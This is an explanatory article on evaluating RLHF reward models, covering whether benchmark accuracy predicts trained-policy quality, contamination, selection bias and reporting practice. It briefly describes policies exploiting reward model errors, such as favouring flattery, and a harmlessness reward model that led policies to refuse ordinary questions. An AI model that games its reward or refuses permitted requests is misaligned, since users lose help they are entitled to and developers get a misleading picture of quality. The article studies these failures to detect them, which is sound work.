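In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first systematic tests of whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the model trained with it. Measuring how much a reward model's errors harm a policy requires the true reward, but nobody can write down what people really want, so they used another reward model in its place. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of eight public preference datasets, flipping a different share of the labels each time. Each of the ten took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 combinations.

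Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Among all policies that drift from the starting policy by no more than a set amount,

regret = (best true reward − this policy's true reward) ÷ (best true reward − worst true reward)

The best possible policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. Since nobody can find either policy in practice, Wen and colleagues estimated the loss with a normalised drop ratio:

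normalised drop ratio = (true reward after optimising for the imperfect reward model − true reward at the start) ÷ (true reward after optimising for the true reward − true reward at the start)

Suppose the starting policy has a true reward of 2.0. Optimising for the true reward raises this to 5.0, and optimising for the imperfect reward model raises it to 4.1. The ratio is 2.1 ÷ 3.0 = 0.7, so the policy achieved 70% of the possible gain. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A ratio of 1 means the reward model's errors did not reduce the gain, and a negative ratio means the policy got worse.

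The researchers measured each imperfect model's accuracy by how often it agreed with the true reward on RewardBench's pairs. The rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling with 1,280 responses per prompt, and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

The policy from the most accurate reward model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-n sampling and 0.52 for PPO. This measure is 1 if that policy always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Choosing the most accurate reward model therefore worked fairly well, but it often didn't produce the best policy.

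The PPO correlation is not very stable. A later comparison of penalties for drifting from the starting policy gave correlations from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a moderate one. The same reward models had given 0.61 in the main experiment, which also had no penalty, so part of that range is probably noise.

Flipping labels at random also produces a different kind of error from those that transfer tests are meant to detect. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers, for example, is wrong in a consistent direction, which a policy can exploit. The correlations could well be lower for such models.

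In a supplementary experiment, Wen and colleagues varied ten reward models by training them on increasingly large portions of the data instead of by flipping labels. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well for these models than for models of different sizes, possibly because the ten were too similar to tell apart. A developer choosing between training datasets faces a somewhat similar comparison, although the portions in this experiment all came from one mixture.

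### Which test pairs predict the policy best

A transfer test uses prompts and responses that differ from those in the intended product. To see how much this matters, Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts but still judged the policies on the original prompts. For PPO, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality weakened steadily as that share grew. Best-of-n sampling was less sensitive to paraphrasing.

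The subject of the prompts also mattered, at least for best-of-n sampling. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. With PPO this pattern disappeared, and accuracy on maths correlated at only 0.15 with results on maths. The researchers suggest that different types of prompts influence each other during PPO training.

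Testing a reward model on responses from the policy it will train gave no consistent benefit. For best-of-n sampling, the correlation was 0.64 when the test used the policy's own responses and 0.75 when it used RewardBench's original mixture. For PPO, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61, respectively.

The quality of the responses had a larger effect. Pairs that compared a middling response with a poor one best predicted best-of-n results. For PPO, the most predictive pairs compared a very good response with a middling one, presumably because PPO pushes the policy towards responses with high rewards, which the reward model then has to score correctly. This is a reason not to rely on HH-RLHF to choose a reward model for PPO, since many of its pairs seem to compare two mediocre answers.

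Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five also raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts.

But annotators have to compare those responses, and five responses make ten possible pairs. Wen and colleagues simulated noisy annotators and fixed the number of comparisons. Extra responses still helped with best-of-n sampling, though the benefit soon shrank when the budget was small, and there was no clear benefit for PPO. A developer who pays for each comparison can therefore expect little from adding responses.

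### Why equally accurate reward models can produce different policies

Optimising a policy for an imperfect reward model favours responses that the model overrates. In the simplest case, the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent random noise. If both follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations σ_r for the true reward and σ for the noise, then

share of the policy's measured reward that is real = σ_r² ÷ (σ_r² + σ²)

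Wen and colleagues calculated the matching accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple formula:

accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ ÷ σ_r) ÷ π

When the noise varies as much as the true reward, accuracy is 75% and the true reward accounts for half of the variance in the measured reward. That share is about 35% at 70% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy, so a few points of accuracy can matter a lot.

The experiments produced clear cases where accuracy was not enough to predict the loss, as it would be if real reward models followed these formulas. With one model as the true reward, increasing n in best-of-n sampling hardly ever lowered the true score. With another, it lowered the true score noticeably for nearly every imperfect model, even though some of the combinations had similar accuracy to those in the first case.

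Systematic errors could explain the difference. Two reward models could both have 75% accuracy, with one making random mistakes and the other overrating flattery. Given 1,280 responses to choose from, the second will tend to pick the most flattering one.

The size of the differences between scores also matters, and accuracy ignores it. Razin and colleagues found that how well RLHF works depends partly on how widely the reward model's scores vary across the policy's own responses. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but scores them all within 0.01 of each other gives PPO a very weak training signal.

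### Best-of-n sampling and PPO on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in use. For best-of-n sampling, they generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard evaluations, covering maths, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models scored the responses, and the researchers graded each model's highest-scoring response as the policy's final answer. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with these grades.

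Two features of the experiment made a high correlation more likely. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a correlation easier to see. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. Stronger policies answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response mattered less. A developer with a strong policy may need harder prompts to see any difference between reward models.

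Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy separately with each of 17 reward models, then measured its average score on nine evaluation tasks. The policy's average was 54.1 before PPO. In the table, "matched" reward models were trained from a Tulu model on data that included the prompts used for PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
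|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained only on Skywork's preference data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Very bad reward models produced bad policies, but among the nine good matched models, the benchmark score made little difference to policy quality. The reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8.

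The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best for best-of-n sampling, but with PPO it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same original Llama model as Tulu, so even a difference in later training was enough to weaken the PPO result. Weakening the penalty for drift did not fix this. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO had a smaller effect.

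The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only five mismatched models, and Malik and colleagues do not establish what causes them. They found that reward models tend to slightly favour responses from their own base model, which may partly explain the effects. They also reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run. This could make the good reward models look more alike than they are, because it hides any run in which the policy improved and then got worse.

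The 17 models' accuracy on PPE's human votes is closer to a transfer test, because those votes come from Chatbot Arena, while the reward models were trained on Tulu's GPT-4o labels, Skywork's preference data or both. In the published scores for the 14 models not trained on flipped labels, accuracy on PPE has a correlation of 0.88 with best-of-16 results. Its correlation with PPO results is −0.29, but there are too few models to distinguish this from no relationship.

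Adding more target datasets would not fix this, because transfer accuracy depends only on the reward model, while the result of PPO also depends on how well the reward model suits the policy. Malik and colleagues recommend taking the recipe for the best reward model instead of the model itself. A developer can use transfer tests to choose the training data and settings, then train the final reward model from the policy's own base model, with prompts like the ones PPO will use.

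### A small best-of-4 test

Le and colleagues supplemented their accuracy matrix with a downstream test, using their reward models to choose the best of four responses. They found that representation anchoring, their remedy for poor transfer, improved the choices on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

Choosing from four responses puts little pressure on a reward model, though. The drift from the original policy, measured by KL divergence, is

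drift = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

This gives 0.64 for four responses, 1.84 for 16 and about 6.2 for 1,280. A fault that affects only unusual responses could go unnoticed at n = 4 and cause serious problems at n = 1,280. Le and colleagues left tests with policy training to future work.

### Predicting results for individual users

Transfer accuracy may predict the trained model's quality less well when the aim is to satisfy particular people. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from individual users. Each user had a list of things a good answer should cover. A language model wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it, and human reviewers confirmed that both were otherwise good.

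The researchers then used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a half-billion-parameter policy. A larger language model graded the results against the users' lists. The table shows how well accuracy on each of three sets of preference pairs predicted the ranking of the six reward models.

| Test set | Rank correlation with best-of-16 results | Rank correlation with PPO results |
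|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Personalised pairs from PRISM | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalised pairs from Chatbot Arena | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Six reward models are far too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the difference between correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 comes from two models swapping fourth and fifth place. The researchers defend the rankings on the grounds that each accuracy figure comes from about a thousand pairs per subject area, but this doesn't make up for the small number of models.

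One model, InternLM2-1.8B, has a very large effect on the correlations, which would be 0.7 and 0.9 without it. It had the lowest benchmark accuracy, averaging about 54%, yet came second in both downstream tests. The 20-billion-parameter model from the same series averaged about 66%, but PPO with that model made the policy worse. A developer choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the larger one.

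The comparison also favours the new benchmark, because the same users' lists determined both its correct answers and the downstream grades, while PRISM and Chatbot Arena contain other people's preferences. Their correlations may be low because agreement with one group of users doesn't reliably predict how well a model satisfies another, but six models are too few to establish that either.

### Checking with a reward model not used in training

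After training a policy, a developer can score its responses with a second reward model that was not used in the training. In October 2026, Lee, Cho and Park did this in *Which Preferences to Train On?* with policies that balance several goals according to an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They had trained the policies with two small reward models, one for each half of HH-RLHF.

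On the new scores, Lee and colleagues' own method stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context, which trains the policy on examples labelled with reward scores, fell far behind the methods that use reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues concluded that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the particular reward models used in its training instead of the qualities those models were supposed to measure.

The check also exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward model. When told to put harmlessness first, policies refused to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while the second reward model gave them negative ones.

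A transfer test on another harmlessness dataset could easily miss this fault. Lee and colleagues did not see the problem on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is the right response, so a reward model that favours every refusal looks accurate. The fault appears only when the test includes ordinary questions, which is a good reason to test a harmlessness reward model on helpfulness data as well.

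A second reward model can also be wrong. When two models disagree, at least one is mistaken, but the scores don't show which. Anyone can settle the yogurt case by reading the response, but other cases will need careful human judgement. Two models trained on the same data may also share a fault and agree on a wrong answer, so the second model should have a different base model and different training data.

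### A three-step procedure

1. Use transfer tests to screen the candidate reward models.
2. Run best-of-n sampling on a few hundred of the intended prompts.
3. Train a policy briefly with each of the remaining candidates, and have people or an unused reward model score the results.

Screening should remove candidates that are clearly worse than the others, especially on the target datasets most like the intended product. A difference of a point or two should not decide between candidates, since the PPO results in RewardBench 2 barely differed across a 19-point range of reward model scores.

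For the best-of-n run, the developer could use the current policy to generate 16 responses to each of 300 prompts. Every candidate reward model scores the same responses, so adding another candidate takes little compute. People then compare each candidate's highest-scoring response (its top response) with one drawn at random from the same 16, without knowing which is which. A useless reward model's top responses would win about half of these comparisons. A win rate of 60% would have a standard error of 2.8 points, so it would be good evidence that the reward model helps. To compare two candidates directly, people need to judge only the prompts for which the two models' top responses differ.

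If people rate several responses to each prompt, the developer can also calculate how much of the possible improvement the reward model captured:

(rating of its pick − average rating) ÷ (highest rating − average rating)

If five responses have ratings of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the reward model picks the one rated 6, the result is (6 − 5) ÷ (8 − 5), or 0.33. Wen and colleagues included this measure in their tests as a small version of the normalised drop ratio.

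The developer can skip the training run if the product only uses best-of-n sampling, but the second step should then use the same n as the product. For PPO, the developer should first retrain any candidate whose base model differs from the policy's. Every run should use the same settings, with two or three random seeds if possible, and last long enough to show whether the policy gets worse after it peaks.

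At each checkpoint, the developer compares the training reward with scores from people or the unused reward model. If the training reward keeps rising while the other scores fall, the policy has started to exploit the reward model's errors. Reading responses from that point on, including answers to ordinary questions, often shows what the errors are.

By then the developer has used the prompts in the last two steps to help choose the reward model, so they need fresh prompts to measure how good it is.

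## Reporting the results

An accuracy of 70% on an independent dataset is a good result if a model trained on that dataset's own labels reaches only 72%. It is less impressive if the developer tried 50 models and published the best one. Readers can't work out either fact themselves, so the developer has to report both.

| What to report | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy, with the rule for splitting the data | Whether related pairs leaked answers from training to test |
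| Transfer accuracy on every target, with its standard error and target ceiling | Whether a low score reflects poor transfer, a hard dataset or chance |
| The name of the target with the worst result | Where the reward model is likely to fail |
| Accuracy for each group of annotators, where people disagree | Whose preferences the scores match |
| The overlap check, with the matching rule, the number of matches and the score without them | Whether the model had already seen test items |
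| Every dataset the developer looked at during development, and how many models they scored on it | How much of the score could be luck |

Developers often leave the overlap check out of their reports. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined 30 language models and found enough information about overlap for only nine. To meet their minimum standard, a developer only had to release the training data, or else publish an overlap figure for each test set and explain the method.

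Stating without evidence that there was no contamination is not enough. OpenAI said there was none in GPT-4's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but the model turned out to solve ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones.

The check should cover the base model as well as the preference data. Qin, Xie and colleagues reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items changed the models' ranking.

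A developer who can't see the base model's training data can check for overlap by giving the model the start of each test prompt and counting how often it completes the rest word for word. This can miss some overlap, because a model may not be able to reproduce a text it trained on. As a precaution, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model. That left little time for test items to reach the base model's training data, but it doesn't rule out overlap with preference data collected later.

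### Why one average misleads

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes that many reward model benchmarks, including RewardBench and RM-Bench, reduce their results to one average. The ranking can then depend on which datasets are in the average. For example, adding a fourth dataset to an average of three could reverse the order of two reward models.

| Invented model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average of three | Dataset 4 | Average of four |
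|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 74% | 72% | 74.0% | 58% | 70.0% |
| B | 73% | 72% | 71% | 72.0% | 70% | 71.5% |

Averaging the transfer gaps instead would not help. Both models have the same target ceilings, so subtracting their scores from those ceilings leaves the difference between the models unchanged.

The weighting of domains can also change which model ranks higher. The overall RewardBench 2 score is a simple average of six domains, so each of the 102 prompts in the ties domain counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 in the focus domain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scores 79.5 overall, ahead of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 78.4. If every prompt counted equally, the Skywork model would lead 84.4 to 80.4.

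Neither weighting is wrong, but a developer should pick weights that match the intended product before seeing the results. Readers with a different product in mind can calculate their own average, because item-by-item results on Malik and colleagues' benchmark are public for 188 models.

The choice of datasets matters partly because they can rank reward models differently. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 report, scores on PPE's human preferences and on RewardBench 2 have a correlation of 0.03. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* cites this as a reason to be suspicious of a model that tops both. The scores that Liu and colleagues list for 26 earlier models give the same correlation, but it changes a lot depending on which models are included.

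| Models compared | Correlation between PPE human preferences and RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| 26 earlier models in the Skywork report | 0.03 |
| The same 26 without QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.23 |
| The same 26 without InternLM2-1.8B | −0.15 |
| The same 26 plus Skywork's eight new models | 0.46 |
| 17 models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves | 0.89 |

The last group includes three models deliberately trained on flipped labels, which do badly on any sensible benchmark and so push the correlation up. The 26 earlier models are mostly competent, and their PPE scores are close together. With so few models, a correlation of 0.03 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.41. A high score on one benchmark is clearly weak evidence of a high score on the other, but the low correlation doesn't show that the two measure unrelated things.

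Results should include a reward model's score on its worst target as well as its average, because the average can hide a low score. QRM-Gemma-2-27B ties for first place among the 26 models on RewardBench 2, with 76.7, but gets only 52.3% on PPE's human preferences, barely better than guessing. Its average of 64.5 is still higher than the 63.0 of FsfairX-LLaMA3, which scores about 63 on both. A developer who wants to please people like Chatbot Arena's voters should choose FsfairX-LLaMA3, but couldn't tell that from the averages.

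### When a test set helps to choose the model

Choosing checkpoints or settings on a target dataset inflates the score there, and the size of the effect can be estimated. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer scores each one on the same 900 pairs. The standard error is 1.53 percentage points, so some checkpoints will score above 70% by luck, and the developer will pick the luckiest. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, the best of 20 scores 1.87 standard errors too high on average:

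1.87 × 1.53 = 2.9 points

The developer would typically report about 72.9% for a model whose true accuracy is 70%.

Checkpoints from one training run tend to make the same mistakes, so they share much of the sampling error in their scores. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table gives the excess in percentage points for 900 pairs and a true accuracy of 70%.

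| Checkpoints tried | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

If some checkpoints really are better than others, the highest score is partly deserved and the excess is usually smaller.

ρ is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, tested five closely related language models on two benchmarks. The typical correlation between two models was about 0.90 across all the questions pooled, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark had 9% of the questions but contributed 91% of the random variation in the average, and the models agreed less on it. The 0.46 figure also depends on the statistical assumptions, and rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects, rather than single questions, as the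 sampling unit.

In a simple average of scores on HelpSteer3, which has 915 test pairs, and PPE, which has 16,038, about 95% of the random variation would come from HelpSteer3. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best average would mostly be selecting for luck on the smaller dataset.

Outsiders seldom know how many models a developer tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could test several versions privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. Yang and Chen report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release. They therefore calculate how many hidden attempts it would take to make a model's lead statistically insignificant. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, 391 of 394 leads over the next-ranked model were not significant even if the developer had made only one attempt.

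Public benchmarks can also influence a reward model during development. Liu and colleagues plotted the Skywork model's average score on six of their seven benchmarks during training. They chose checkpoints using their own human-verified data, so the calculation for 20 checkpoints doesn't apply directly, but seeing the benchmark scores could have affected other decisions. The seventh benchmark, RewardBench 2, was not yet out, so it is the most independent test of the seven.

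Developers can avoid inflated results by leaving one test dataset unused until every decision is final, then scoring the chosen model on it once and publishing the result, whatever it is. This dataset should come from a source the developer has not used before. Holding out half of a familiar dataset keeps lucky selection from inflating the score, but the developer will still have chosen settings that suit that dataset's annotators. If the developer changes the model because of the result, the next version needs a new final test dataset.

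### Proposals for keeping tests honest

Disclosure depends on developers' honesty, so researchers have proposed tests that are harder to game. Wang made three suggestions in 2025.

Leaderboards could label every reward model as open-source (with public training data), open-weight or closed. RewardBench already has a narrower version of this. Ai2's *reward-bench* code, which runs the leaderboard, contains a contamination note and a list of contaminated models. Wang objects to flagging contamination because outsiders can only check developers who publish their data, so a flag encourages everyone else to keep theirs hidden. Openness labels would remove that incentive and take almost no work. But they don't show whether a particular score is inflated, and a company with good business reasons for secrecy would get the same label as one that had trained on the test set. As of late 2026, leaderboards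 do not seem to have adopted these labels.

Another suggestion is to keep the test data private, as Scale AI does for its SEAL leaderboards of language models. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it works. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works this way.

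The main drawback of keeping the test data private is that the results are harder to trust. Outsiders can't check for bad labels, which is a serious problem when reasonable people disagree about the right answer, and the organisation running the test may have clients among the companies it ranks. Testing a closed model also means sending every prompt to the model's owner, who could store it and train on it. If a reward model's weights are public, the test's owner can avoid this by running the model on its own computers.

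Private tests have not become standard for reward models. In September 2026, *Diffusion Reward Models* still used RewardBench 2, PPE and other public benchmarks. Any fixed public test can leak into training data over time, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. Adding new items regularly would help, but it is expensive and makes scores from different years hard to compare.

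Some test-makers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data. This works only if developers cooperate and nobody copies the items without the string.

Wang's last suggestion is a standard training run, which would train the same policy with each reward model and rank the reward models by the quality of the resulting policies. This would be much harder to game, but Wang concedes that it would take a lot of resources. It could also be unfair, because PPO worked best in Malik and colleagues' experiments when the reward model and policy came from the same base model. They tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, since mixing tokenizers is complicated. A fair standard would therefore need several policies and several times the resources.

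There seems to be no shared training run yet, though some developers run their own. Wang criticised the Skywork-Reward-V2 report for not including a training run, and the current version has one in an appendix. A shared best-of-16 test would need less compute than a training run, but it would not measure how well a reward model works with PPO.

### A sample report

This example and its datasets are invented. A company has trained a reward model, Heron, on its own employees' requests for help with office work. It wants to use Heron for best-of-16 sampling in an assistant for office workers at other companies. The margins of error are two standard errors.

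| Invented target | Used during development? | Pairs | Transfer accuracy | Target ceiling | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions | Yes | 2,000 | 72.0% ± 2.0 | 76.0% | 4.0 |
| Everyday chat | Yes | 3,000 | 70.0% ± 1.7 | 73.0% | 3.0 |
| Health questions | No | 1,200 | 58.0% ± 2.8 | 71.0% | 13.0 |
| Another company's office requests | No (final target, opened once) | 900 | 69.0% ± 3.1 | 74.0% | 5.0 |

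| Other items | Invented result for Heron |
|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 76.0% ± 1.4 on 4,000 pairs, with all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split |
| Worst target | Health questions, with the lowest accuracy and the largest gap |
| Accuracy by group, everyday chat | 71.5% for annotators under 60 (2,400 pairs) and 64.0% for those aged 60 or over (600 pairs) |
| Overlap with preference data | 14 of 7,100 test pairs shared 13 consecutive words with a training pair; removing them changed no score by more than 0.2 points |
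| Overlap with the base model | The base model completed none of 200 test prompts word for word; its training data is not public |
| Selection | The company compared 12 checkpoints on coding questions and everyday chat, so those two scores may be slightly high |

These results support a trial of best-of-16 sampling on office requests. Heron came within five points of a model trained on the other company's data, and nobody had used that dataset to choose the checkpoint.

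The company should leave health questions out of the trial. Heron scored only 58% on the health data, and noisy labels can't explain this, because a model trained on that data reached 71%. Heron's average across the four targets was 67.3%, so reporting only the average would have hidden its low score on health.

The company should check the lower score among older annotators before a wider release. The two age groups judged different pairs, so the gap could come from the topics they asked about. During the trial, the company can have people from both groups judge the same responses. If it later decides to train the assistant with PPO, it should do a short training run first.
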